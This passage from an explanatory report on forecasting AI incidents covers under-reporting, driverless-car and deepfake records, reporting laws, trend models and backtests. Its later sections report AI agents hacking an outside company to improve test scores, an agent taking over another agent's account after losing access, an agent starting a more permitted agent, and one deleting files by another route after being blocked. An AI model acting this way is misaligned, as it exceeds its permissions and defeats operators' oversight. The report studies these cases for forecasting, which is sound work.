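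The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make an event more likely to be on the other. AI databases break this assumption because they draw on much of the same news. If shared sources raised the overlap from 20 to 30, the estimated total would fall to 80 and the apparent share would rise to 88%. In an extreme case, *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset of aviation accidents, abandoned a planned capture–recapture estimate using two global accident lists because the dataset already contained both. The paper adds that statistical models of dependence between lists cannot fix this problem. An estimate using the MIT tracker and the AI Incident Database would fail in the same way, since one supplies all the reports for the other.

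Even a sound estimate of under-reporting may not apply to the next period. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that the UN migration agency's records include 53% to 72% of fatal incidents. Overall under-reporting stayed fairly stable over time, but the paper warns that this may hide two opposite changes: large incidents became more likely to be recorded, while the average incident became smaller.

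The recording share depends on the kind of harm, as with the viral chatbot answer and the credit-scoring model. It also depends on the company, since databases built on media coverage over-represent large ones, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, notes that emotional dependence on a chatbot builds up slowly and seldom produces a reportable event. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered cases of deceptive behaviour by AI systems from posts on X, concludes that only developers' internal monitoring data could reveal how many cases are missing. An analyst should therefore estimate a separate share for each type of harm where possible. For very common or very private harms, Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and company data instead of incident reports.

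Often the records support only a range, such as the 0.6 to 1.5 harms per 1,000 tasks in the opening example. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests calculating bounds on the trend that widen as the fraction of unreported incidents grows.

### Checking the media-based record of driverless cars

California requires every company that tests driverless cars on public roads to report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and its autonomous mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues used these DMV reports to check how much an analyst could learn from the AI Incident Database alone. The database held 75 driverless-car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, drawn from 565 reports, and 57% of the months had no incidents.

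The comparison of the two series reportedly covers 85 months, but its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the DMV had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. Shifting the media-based series by two months to allow for slow coverage raised the correlation to 0.199, but no shift of up to six months gave a statistically significant result.

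They also sorted each month into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", using the level of incidents and the recent trend. The two records put the month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses such agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

**κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

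Part of this poor result was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the DMV series had no months in that phase. The two records agreed in 13 of the other 39 months. They also cover different events. The database's 75 incidents come from several states and include allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software and a case where the navigation app Waze directed drivers towards a wildfire. The low kappa therefore reflects differences in scope as well as missing reports, so it is not a sound basis for estimating a recording share.

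Comparing structural breaks is more useful for forecasting. Abraham and colleagues used an algorithm called PELT, which divides a series into stretches with different averages. It adds a penalty for each extra break so that small fluctuations aren't counted as breaks.

| Break in DMV collisions | Break in the AI Incident Database |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | None |
| February 2021 | February 2021 |
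| December 2021 | None |
| None | October 2022 |
| August 2023 | None |
| November 2024 | November 2024 |

Three of the DMV's five breaks do not appear in the media-based record. Abraham and colleagues think these reflect changes to testing during the pandemic and the Cruise suspension. When they ran the algorithm on Cruise's collisions alone, it placed a break within three months of the suspension.

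From December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage data, the cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and the database gained 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was flat and the rate per mile drifted downwards. Abraham and colleagues interpret this as a sign that incidents continued because the cars were driving more, not because they were becoming more dangerous. The decline had a p-value of 0.274, so chance could easily have produced it even if the underlying rate had not changed. The calculation also divides incidents from several states by miles driven in California alone.

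Finally, Abraham and colleagues asked what a knowledgeable person could recover by reading the incident reports. They set aside the Tesla cases, because a human was supervising the car, and concentrated on California. They also assumed that companies seldom make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mostly on miles driven. Three events stood out: a collision between a Waymo car and a bus in February 2016, which marked the arrival of the risk; a Cruise crash in June 2022, as competition was speeding up deployment; and Cruise's exit after October 2023. They say that this reading recovered two of the boundaries most important for policy, the start and end of the period of greatest risk.

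This is encouraging, but it is a weak test because Abraham and colleagues did the reading themselves, with the DMV results in the same paper, and no separate panel of experts tried it without those results. They also assumed that the harm rate does not rise, so the reading could not have detected a rise. They acknowledge that it identifies changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk. Forecasters can still use it to identify changes in deployment, because the reports name companies, places and launch dates that a monthly count leaves out.

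### Deepfakes and a weak measure of exposure

No authority counts deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues could not check their second case against a mandatory record. They took 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering March 2017 to September 2025. To measure exposure, they added up the stars, or user bookmarks, of eight popular face-swapping and voice-cloning tools on the code-sharing website GitHub. Each star lost half its weight every 24 months because they assumed that old tools fall out of use.

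Abraham and colleagues then fitted the regression with the search index and looked for breaks in the gap between the actual and expected number of incidents. The algorithm found the main break in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. For the remaining 43 months, the gap averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean, and they describe the change as irreversible.

They varied several of their choices:

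| Choice varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Stars lose half their weight in 6 or 12 months | Main break in February 2022 |
| Stars lose half their weight in 24 months | Main break in September 2021 |
| Allowance for erratic counts, from 0.5 to 2.0 | Same low-then-high pattern |
| Penalty for extra breaks, from 3.0 to 7.5 | Same three stretches |
| Penalty for extra breaks, from 1.0 to 2.5 | Five stretches, the highest starting in January 2023 |

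A shift from a low level to a high one appears in most of these checks, but its date varies. The 24-month rerun puts the break six months earlier than the main analysis does, even though both used the same half-life. Abraham and colleagues link March 2022 to the release of the tools Roop and FaceFusion, but in their appendix they say that Roop set off the viral growth of 2023.

Whether the change looks irreversible depends on the penalty. With a penalty that gives five stretches, the last one, from February to September 2025, lies almost exactly at the long-run mean. It has the most incidents per month of any stretch (13.2), but stars had grown so much by then that the model predicted a count of that size. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had subsided or the measure of exposure had just grown faster than the incidents.

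That question is hard to answer because stars measure programmers' interest. One person can star a tool and never use it, while another makes thousands of fakes with a commercial app that has no GitHub page. The eight tools were the leading ones in December 2025, so the list may omit tools that mattered in 2018 and later disappeared. Abraham and colleagues also rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100, so measured exposure can grow at most tenfold, however much the real number of users grew. Changing the half-life cannot reveal these problems, because every version uses the same stars. A better check would replace the stars with app downloads or web traffic.

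The unexplained part of the regression is not a harm rate either, because the equation includes a time trend, and b₁ and b₂ would absorb a steady rise in harm per user. The safest conclusion for a forecaster is that the record of deepfake incidents changed character sometime between late 2021 and early 2023. Even with the corrected counts, forecasts from three standard models ranged from 2.6 to 16.4 incidents a month for the following year.

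Abraham and colleagues also tested whether 22 policies and initiatives had changed the number of recorded incidents. They found a significant fall after TikTok's August 2020 policy update, and infer that rules work when a platform can enforce them. But they compared the three months before each event with the three months after, at a time when the database was gaining about one deepfake incident every four months, so one or two reports could have decided the result.

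### Reporting laws as a source of breaks

A new reporting duty, like the rule that made courts report every invented citation, can raise the count without any rise in harm. Suppose that 1,000 harmful events happen every year, of which 100 are serious. Before the duty takes effect, the record includes 30 of the serious events and 70 of the others. Afterwards, it includes 90 of the serious events and still 70 of the others. The count rises from 100 to 160, and an analyst who still assumes that 10% of events are recorded will conclude that harm has grown by 60%.

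Reporting deadlines can also make the correction for late reports too large. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act gives companies 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. If only a fifth of incidents used to be reported within a month, an analyst would have multiplied the latest month's count by five to estimate the total. Once nearly all incidents are reported within 15 days, the same correction turns 10 incidents into an estimated 50.

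The size of the break depends on what each law covers. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries caused by stolen models or loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, even if nobody is hurt. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, adopts California's definition. An earlier draft of the act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, so a forecast based on that draft would have assumed far fewer reports. Illinois has also passed a law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

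These duties are narrow enough to miss prominent events. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI. Most of the new reports will also not be public. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's reports go to several authorities with no duty to combine or publish them, and that California and New York do not require public disclosure either, so they expect little growth in public incident data. A regulator's own file, however, starts from zero when the duty begins, so it will grow rapidly in its first years whether or not harm increases.

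Incidents can also change the law. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes how alarm over rogue AI systems led the governor to order new safety rules in September 2026. When a cluster of harms leads to broader reporting requirements, the recording share rises soon after the harm rate does. Recorded counts can then stay high even after the harm rate falls, and the analyst may mistake a brief spike for a lasting increase.

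Unlike most structural breaks, those caused by new reporting rules have dates that an analyst can look up in advance. The most useful precaution is to label every entry with the channel through which it arrived, and to keep a separate count of those that would have entered under the old rules. If the total jumps when a law takes effect and the old channels stay level, the law is the more likely cause. However, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* warns that the prospect of fines discourages voluntary reports, so the old channels may shrink. The analyst can also check severity. A law that requires reports only of serious incidents should raise only their number, so if minor incidents rise at the same time, more harm or more media coverage becomes a better explanation.

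## Fitting a trend and backtesting it

If reporting rules stay the same, the simplest forecast extends the recent trend. Sidhu and colleagues describe incident forecasting as an established practice in other safety-critical fields, whereas research on AI incidents has mostly examined causes and patterns in past cases. The standard method, count regression, needs only yearly totals and predicts the number of recorded incidents, not the amount of harm.

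### Count regression

A Poisson regression treats each year's count as a random draw around an expected count μ(t), and assumes that incidents occur independently of each other. If growth changed speed around 2021, the expected count can follow

**log μ(t) = a + bt + c·max(0, t − 2021)**

Here t is the calendar year, a sets the level, b is the growth rate up to 2021 and c is the change in that rate afterwards. The last term is zero up to 2021, then c in 2022, 2c in 2023 and so on. Because the equation is in logarithms, the expected count is multiplied by e^b each year until 2021 and by e^(b+c) each year afterwards. Software finds the values of a, b and c that make the observed counts most probable.

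Suppose b is 0.10 and c is 0.27. The expected count then grows by 11% a year before 2021 and by 45% a year after it, so a count of 100 incidents in 2021 rises to about 300 in 2024. Without the change of slope, it would rise to 135.

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the fitted growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of the three factors in the counting identity: exposure, the harm rate and the recording share. A low but constant recording share changes only the intercept, a, which is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than levels.

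In a Poisson model the variance equals the mean. If the expected count is 200, about 90% of outcomes should fall between 177 and 223. Real incidents often arrive in clusters, for example when an election produces a wave of fake videos or an editor searches a country's old newspapers. A negative binomial model allows for this with an extra parameter α:

**variance = μ + αμ²**

With α = 0.05, the 90% range around 200 widens to about 130 to 280. To choose between the models, an analyst can square each year's error, divide it by that year's expected count and average the results, with a small correction for the number of fitted parameters. A Poisson model is suitable if the result is near 1, but the negative binomial is needed if it is much larger.

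### Partial years and prediction intervals

The current year is incomplete, so forecasters scale up its count, as in a nowcast. If the record usually holds 60% of a year's incidents by the end of August, they would scale a count of 180 at that point up to 300 for the full year. One unusually large batch in July would inflate that estimate.

A prediction interval has to allow for uncertainty about the growth rate as well as for chance variation around the trend. Simulation can combine the two:

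1. Draw a plausible set of values for a, b and c, for instance by reshuffling the model's past errors and refitting it.
2. Calculate the expected count for each future year.
3. Draw a random count for each year from a negative binomial distribution.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and, for a 90% interval, take the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

All the simulated futures use the same equation. If none of them includes a new reporting law or a levelling-off in AI use, the interval does not account for those possibilities.

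### A forecast from the AI Incident Database

In 2025, a team of forecasters applied this method to the AI Incident Database. They fitted a Poisson model with a change of slope at 2021, some extra flexibility in the curve and more weight on recent years. A further step kept the forecast totals from falling. They chose 2021 because recorded incidents began to rise markedly at about that time. But the database launched only in 2020, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, so the change of slope may partly reflect when people began recording incidents as they happened.

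The team tested the model on 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time fitting it to earlier years and predicting one year ahead. The baseline took the average of the last three years and scaled it by recent growth.

| Year | Recorded | Model | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
| Average error | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

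The baseline was closer in two of the three years, so the model's better average depends entirely on 2024. The model's forecasts were also too low in all three years. A pure Poisson interval around its 2023 forecast would have run from about 102 to 138 and missed the outcome, which is a good reason to use a wider negative binomial distribution, as the team did in its simulations.

The median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 438 in 2026 and 1,902 in 2030, with a 90% interval for 2030 of about 1,250 to 2,500. The team describes this as a 6- to 11-fold increase. The multiples are relative to the 215 incidents in the team's data for 2024, so they imply growth of 35% to 49% a year over six years, rather than the 43% to 62% a year they would imply over five.

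The median path grows by about 44% a year from 2025, almost exactly the growth from 2023 to 2024 in the same data. This is also close to the 50% a year that Booth (2026) reported in TIME for 2022 to 2024. Although the model has multiple components, it roughly continues the latest growth rate for another six years.

A second model divides the total among seven risk categories. It fits a smooth curve to each category's share, gives extra weight to categories that have recently surged, and adjusts its forecasts for distant years partly back towards each category's historical share and an equal split. The team concluded that malicious use, misinformation and system safety failures would grow fastest, and recommended that policy focus on them.

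| Category | 2024 | 2030 (median) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 4 | 82 | 20.5 |
| Human–computer interaction | 10 | 190 | 19.0 |
| Misinformation | 40 | 419 | 10.5 |
| Privacy and security | 12 | 123 | 10.3 |
| Malicious use | 83 | 691 | 8.3 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 26 | 181 | 7.0 |
| System safety failures | 40 | 206 | 5.2 |

The three categories the team singled out are the largest in 2030, but system safety failures grow more slowly than any other category. The high growth multiples at the top of the table are also doubtful. Socioeconomic harms jump from 4 to 20 in the first year, probably because the model pulls small categories towards an equal share.

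The backtests covered only the totals, so the accuracy of the category forecasts is unknown. Smooth curves may also fit the data poorly. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted media reports into 14 themes and found that some took up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others came and went.

The team stated these assumptions:

- Reporting effort and the definitions of the categories stay the same.
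- Incidents occur independently of each other.
- Recent trends in the number and mix of incidents continue.
- No future policy changes the number of incidents.
- Incidents keep increasing indefinitely, although in reality growth would probably level off once adoption is complete.
- The partial data for 2025 follow the calendar pattern of earlier years.

The team expected the first assumption to fail, because European rules should improve detection and raise the recorded count in the short term. Recording 1,902 incidents in 2030 would also require the database's few editors to add almost 160 a month, so the count could level off only because they run out of time.

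### What the database recorded afterwards

The Stanford total of 362 incidents for 2025 is 20% above the median forecast of 302. Some of the gap may come from revisions to the data. The Stanford total for 2024 is 18 higher than the team's, and Stanford HAI notes that the database keeps adding incidents to past years.

The 2026 figures are harder to compare. Atherton publishes the range of record numbers that the AI Incident Database adds each quarter, and by mid-November the numbers had reached at least 1828.

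| Period | New record numbers | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | at least 210 | about 60 |

Since the start of February, the database has added at least 467 record numbers, more than the 438 incidents forecast for the whole of 2026. But many of the records concern events before 2026. Of the first 122 incidents in Atherton's list for May to July, 72 are dated 2026. If the same proportion holds for all 467, only about 275 happened in 2026. Later batches may contain a larger share of 2026 incidents, and editors will still be adding incidents from that year in 2027 and beyond.

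The forecast for 2026 currently looks too low or too high, depending on which count we use. A forecaster can avoid this problem by stating in advance whether to count incidents by the date they were added or the date they occurred, and on what day to take the total.

### The OECD monitor projection

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) projected monthly incidents and hazards in the OECD's monitor to 2030, using data from January 2018 to October 2024. The monthly count averaged about 20 in 2018, passed 500 by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024.

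They used exponential smoothing, which estimates the current level of a series by giving the most weight to recent months. In its simplest form,

**new level = α × latest count + (1 − α) × previous level**

where α is between 0 and 1. Versions that allow for growth also estimate a trend and extend it into the future.

| Scenario | Monthly count by 2030 | Assumption about regulation |
|---|---|---|
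| Worst case | Above 2,500 | Adoption of AI goes unchecked |
| Average case | About 1,000 | Regulation slows growth but may not contain it |
| Best case | Possibly below the 2024 level, after a decline from 2025 | Strong oversight |

Exponential smoothing estimates the starting level and recent trend from past counts. It uses no information about laws or enforcement, so linking a trend to regulation is a judgement. An invented example shows how much the forecast depends on the trend. If the monthly count starts at 600 in October 2024, adding 26 each month gives about 2,500 by the end of 2030, adding 5 gives 970, and subtracting 5 gives 230. Even if the last projection is labelled "strong oversight", a regulator can't work out from it how much oversight would produce that decline.

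Cebrian and colleagues offer some evidence that intervention works. They examined more than 1,400 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023 that users wrote to "jailbreak" chatbots, or get around their safeguards. OpenAI made ChatGPT harder to jailbreak in June 2023, and the number of prompts then fell. They projected the earlier rise past June and treated the gap between the projected and actual numbers as the effect of the update. But they had only about six months of data from before the update and no comparison group, and a company's fix to its own product is poor evidence about the effect of a law on all AI incidents.

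The same paper also simulates how a regulator's choices affect reporting. When the regulator handles mostly experts' reports, experts report more and ordinary users report less. The projection to 2030 does not include this adaptation.

The projection is hard to check against later figures because the OECD changed its classification method in November 2024, the month after the data ended. Stanford HAI's figures from the monitor, which count incidents only, show a peak of 435 in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326. Compared with the old peak of 844, these figures appear to match the best case.

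Including hazards gives a different result. The total on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* rose from about 18,935 around 10 November 2026 to about 19,660 on 5 December. That is 29 a day, or nearly 900 a month, close to the level the average case reaches in 2030. Some of the increase may come from relabelling older entries, although the OECD's description of its method also gives an average of 30 incidents and hazards a day. Neither comparison is a fair test of the model. That would require refitting it to the relabelled series up to October 2024 and comparing its forecasts with later counts from the same series.

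### What a backtest can establish

A good backtest shows how large a method's errors were in conditions like those of the test years, and whether the method did better than a simple alternative. The test is fair only if it uses what a forecaster could have known at the time. Using today's version of the database breaks this rule because it includes incidents that editors added later.

The choice of model can also depend on hindsight. In the equation above, the term for the change of slope is zero in every year up to 2021. Fitting the model to those years for the 2022 test could not have produced an estimate of c, and the estimate for the 2023 test would have rested on a single year. A forecaster at the end of 2021 would have had little reason to include the term.

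Prediction intervals also need testing on data that was not used to set their width. The AI Incident Database team adjusted the width of its intervals until all three test years fell inside. A slightly narrower setting had missed 2023. Those three years therefore cannot show that the intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time.

The range for 2030 may also be too narrow. The intervals in the backtest had an average relative width of 1.68. If this means the width divided by the central forecast, as it usually does, the relative width for 2030 is only 0.66, even though a forecast made several years further ahead should be less certain.

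One-year backtests are weak evidence of how accurate a five-year forecast will be. Starting from 215 incidents, annual growth of 43% gives 308 after one year and annual growth of 62% gives 348, a gap of 13%. The model's average error in the backtests was 11%, so it would be hard to distinguish these rates from the backtest results. After five years, the two forecasts are about 1,300 and 2,400.

More test years would help with chance errors and long horizons, but they would not show how a model performs under conditions absent from all of those years. The insurance company's forecaster would have passed every backtest before the upgrade. The incident model's largest miss came in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. A single miss is not enough to show that the release was the cause. But an average over all the test years hides the errors that matter most to someone expecting another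 large change in use, so it is better to report each year's error along with what changed that year.

### Events that have never happened

Trend fitting fails for a type of harm with no recorded cases, because the best-fitting expected count is zero. An upper bound is still possible if each of n independent trials has the same probability p of producing the event. The chance of seeing no events is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

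**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well once n exceeds about 30.

Suppose AI agents have paid 1 million invoices, with no recorded case of anyone stealing money by manipulating an agent. If every theft would be recorded, the bound is 3 thefts per million invoices. When use grows to 10 million invoices and nothing else changes, the record is compatible with up to 30 expected thefts. If only a share s of thefts would be recorded, the bound rises to 3/(ns), so with a share of 10% the record is compatible with up to 300. Abraham and colleagues similarly say that the first of their six phases, "no evidenced occurrence", reflects limits in detection and reporting rather than a guarantee that no harm has occurred.

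The million payments may also amount to far fewer than a million independent trials. If a flaw affects every agent built on a given version of a model, and the company has used five versions, then n is 5 for that kind of flaw. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 45% on the chance that the next version has such a flaw. By the same formula, three out of three successes in the interval backtest would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%, even if the team had not adjusted the width.

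The bound no longer holds after a change of regime. Most of the million payments were made before fraudsters had much reason to attack, so they never tested the agents against a serious attempt. Suppose wider use makes such attacks worthwhile and 1 in 10,000 payments then leads to a theft. Paying ten million invoices would then result in 1,000 thefts, more than 30 times as many as the bound appeared to allow.

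## Finding the causes that wider deployment will change

Wider deployment brings many changes that old incident records cannot show, such as fraudsters' growing interest in agents that pay invoices. A forecaster can find these changes in advance by tracing how each type of incident happens and asking who would act differently once many more people use the system.

### Listing the causes

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, uses the term "chain of harm" for the events that lead from the deployment of an AI system to the harm. A forecaster who works from incident records has to extend the chain to the point where someone reports the harm. The procedure has four steps:

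1. Choose one type of incident and write down every link from use to harm to report.
2. Name who acts at each link.
3. Ask what that party would do differently after wider deployment.
4. Sort each answer into more exposure, a different mix of uses, or changed behaviour.

For thefts from agents that pay invoices, the list might look like this:

| Link | Who acts | Possible change after wider deployment | Kind of change |
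|---|---|---|---|
| A company lets an agent pay invoices | Operator | More companies do so | More exposure |
| The company has few controls on payments | Operator | Small firms with weak controls join | Different mix |
| A fraudster sends a doctored invoice | Attacker | Attacks become worth planning | Changed behaviour |
| The agent accepts it | Developer | The developer trains the agent to spot fakes | Changed behaviour |
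| An employee approves the payment | Operator | Staff approve without looking | Changed behaviour |
| The company makes the theft public | Reporter | Companies stop announcing a familiar fraud | Changed behaviour |

If wider deployment only increases use, the forecaster multiplies the old rate by the expected amount of use. If it changes the mix of groups, the forecaster needs a separate rate for each group, as with the court-filing tool. If it changes how people behave, the old rates are wrong, and the forecaster needs an experiment, a model of people's decisions, or evidence of how people responded to a similar change.

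In this invented example, agents pay 10 million invoices in a year. Theft affects 1 in 100,000 of the 9 million invoices they pay for large firms and 4 in 100,000 of the 1 million they pay for small firms, which makes 130 thefts. The next year, agents pay 100 million invoices, half of them for small firms.

| Forecast | Thefts |
|---|---|
| Exposure grows, mix and behaviour stay the same | 1,300 |
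| The mix changes too | 2,500 |
| The mix changes, and developers stop half of the thefts | 1,250 |
| The mix changes, and fraudsters try twice as often | 5,000 |

Usage data can take the forecaster from 1,300 to 2,500, but cannot help to choose between 1,250 and 5,000.

A long chain may have a dozen uncertain links, and small changes multiply. If three links each let through 1.5 times as much harm as before, total harm is about 3.4 times as high. The safeguards that work best today deserve the most attention. If a check that catches 90% of errors starts catching only 80%, twice as many errors get through and harm doubles. Losing a check that catches only 10% would raise harm by just 11%.

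Hoffmann's six mechanisms of harm are a useful checklist for the second step. She derived them from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, then sorted a random sample of 200 to check they also fit newer incidents.

| Mechanism | Example | Whose response to ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Apps that make fake nude images | The apps' developers and customers |
| Misuse | Hackers using ChatGPT for phishing | Malicious users, and developers who add safeguards |
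| Attacks on AI systems | Prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards | Attackers and developers |
| AI failures | Wrongful arrests after faulty face matches | Developers, and organisations that buy the system |
| Failures of human oversight | Drivers who stop watching the road | Supervisors, and designers of the controls |
| Integration harm | Shopping searches that promote vaccine misinformation | The organisation that deploys the system |

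Several mechanisms can operate in one incident. Hoffmann suspects that journalists under-report integration harm and over-report misuse, so a mechanism with few entries may still matter.

### Operators and users

The insurance company that checked less after its AI improved was invented, but Dell'Acqua (2022) tested the same idea in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés with AI recommendations of randomly varied quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés, were more likely to accept its choice automatically and assessed candidates less accurately than those with the worse AI.

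Incident records contain many failed checks but rarely include cases in which a reviewer caught the error, so they cannot show that checking declines as systems improve. They are more useful for showing why a check failed. Hoffmann describes how the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sat an English test for someone else. The software flagged 97% of recordings over three years. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, yet they agreed to invalidate more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled visas as a result.

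Adding reviewers as use grows prevents fewer false accusations than a simple calculation suggests if the reviewers trust the software for the same reasons. If two reviewers each wrongly accepted 20% of the software's false flags, and they judged independently, only 4% would get past both. But if their mistakes overlapped, the figure could be as high as 20%.

Why a check failed also determines how wider deployment will affect it. The US road-safety regulator blames some crashes on "automation complacency", which combines too much trust in the system with the difficulty of watching passively for long periods. But in many of the crashes it investigated, the car had handed control back less than a second before impact. Even an attentive driver could have done little in that time, so a forecast of such crashes depends more on the developer's design than on drivers' habits.

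Many US states require doctors to consult NarxCare, a tool that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, and in some states police can see the data without a warrant. Hoffmann reports that doctors who fear losing their licences rely heavily on the scores, even when patients need the medicine. If more states made the tool compulsory, doctors might overrule it less often even if its accuracy stayed the same.

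Economists have long disagreed about how much people respond to added safety by taking more risks. Peltzman (1975), in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, estimated that drivers' responses and other offsets had cancelled almost all the benefit of compulsory safety devices in American cars. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that seat belts did reduce deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that drivers wearing seat belts became more careless.

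Given this dispute, a forecaster should estimate the size of the offset. If a developer halves a system's error rate, harm halves if there is no offset and stays the same if the offset is full. In the insurance example, the offset was more than full, and harm rose. The response may also differ between users. According to Hoffmann, people who know little about AI tend to rely on it more, while those who know a lot sometimes reject good advice. If later adopters know less than early ones, average reliance will rise even if no individual's reliance changes.

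### Attackers

The website *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 289 published reports of cyberattacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which attackers used or probably used AI. It separates attacks in which AI assisted a human from those in which AI did attack work semi-autonomously or on its own.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI assisted a human | AI did attack work | Share in which AI did attack work |
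|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 67 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 98 | 79 | 45% |

At the end of 2024, none of the 27 attacks had been AI-run. A forecaster could have used the formula for events that have never happened to put a 95% upper bound of 10.5% on the AI-run share. The share exceeded that bound in 2025, and the 2026 share is more than four times the bound. The formula assumes that every attack has the same chance of being AI-run, but that chance was rising fast.

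The site carries a warning that it counts published reports, which reflect what people noticed and wrote up. Only 57 of the 289 attacks have two or more independent publishers, and the evidence for AI use is thin in 33. Reporters may also prefer attacks run by AI because they are more newsworthy. The ratio of AI-run to assisted attacks on the site rose from 0.19 in 2025 to 0.81 in 2026. If the true mix had stayed the same, AI-run attacks would have had to become about four times as likely to reach the site, relative to assisted ones. That change seems too large for reporting to be the whole explanation.

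Even if the increase is real, wider deployment may not have caused it, since models also became much more capable during those two years. This matters for a forecast because, if capability is the main cause, attacks run by AI will keep increasing even if the number of legitimate users levels off.

MIT's incident tracker also shows a shift towards deliberate harm. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a larger share of recorded incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents. Some of this growth followed wider access to existing technology. Hoffmann notes that image generators had existed since about 2017, but incidents involving pornographic content surged once "nudify" apps became widely available.

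Attackers also learn the rules that automated systems follow. TikTok sometimes removed a post automatically once enough users had flagged it, whether or not it violated any policy, so right-wing trolls organised mass complaints against influencers from minority groups. As more platforms use a rule like this, attackers gain more by learning to exploit it. By contrast, most attacks on AI systems themselves in the AI Incident Database took place in experiments and harmed nobody. Those experiments show that the weaknesses exist, but they provide almost no evidence of how often criminals will exploit them for money.

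### Groups of AI agents

As more people use AI agents, the agents encounter each other more often. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so opportunities for interaction can grow much faster than the number of agents. A harm rate measured on agents working alone leaves out harms that arise when agents interact.

Agents in a team could be less careful than one working alone if each leaves the checking to the others. With mass adoption, each person or company also tends to have a separate agent, and these agents may compete for things in short supply, such as appointments or concert tickets.

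A forecaster should therefore add interaction between agents as a link in the chain. The size of its effect is hard to estimate in advance, partly because operators may respond by limiting what their agents can do together.

Some known cases already involve several agents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, describes hundreds of OpenAI agents that coordinated through a message board and hacked an outside company to improve their performance on a cybersecurity test. *Scheming in the wild* includes a case in which an operator revoked an agent's access to the chat platform Discord and the agent then took over another agent's account. In another case, a Gemini agent that was allowed only to plan reportedly started a second agent with permission to change files. A restriction on one agent may therefore fail if that agent can use a less restricted one. When listing causes, it is safer to count the permissions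 available to the whole group.

### Developers

After a developer fixes a flaw, past incidents may no longer predict future ones. *Scheming in the wild* mentions an incident involving the coding company Replit. The incident first came to light on X and attracted so much attention that Replit updated its agent. If the update worked, a forecaster who kept projecting such incidents at the old rate would predict too many.

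In the MIT tracker, the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen. This does not by itself show that fixes have succeeded more broadly, because the number of such incidents can rise while their share falls. If they went from 60 of 100 incidents to 90 of 300, their share would halve even though their number rose by 50%. To credit developers with an improvement, a forecaster needs the number of failures per unit of use for the systems that received the fix.

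Many fixes close one route to a harm but leave others open. In one case in *Scheming in the wild*, an AI system that was blocked from deleting files found another way to delete them. Hoffmann describes a similar problem in security, where defending a model against one attack often does not protect it against others like it. Developers also have a reason to keep some safeguards loose, because a filter strict enough to stop all phishing emails would block many ordinary ones too.

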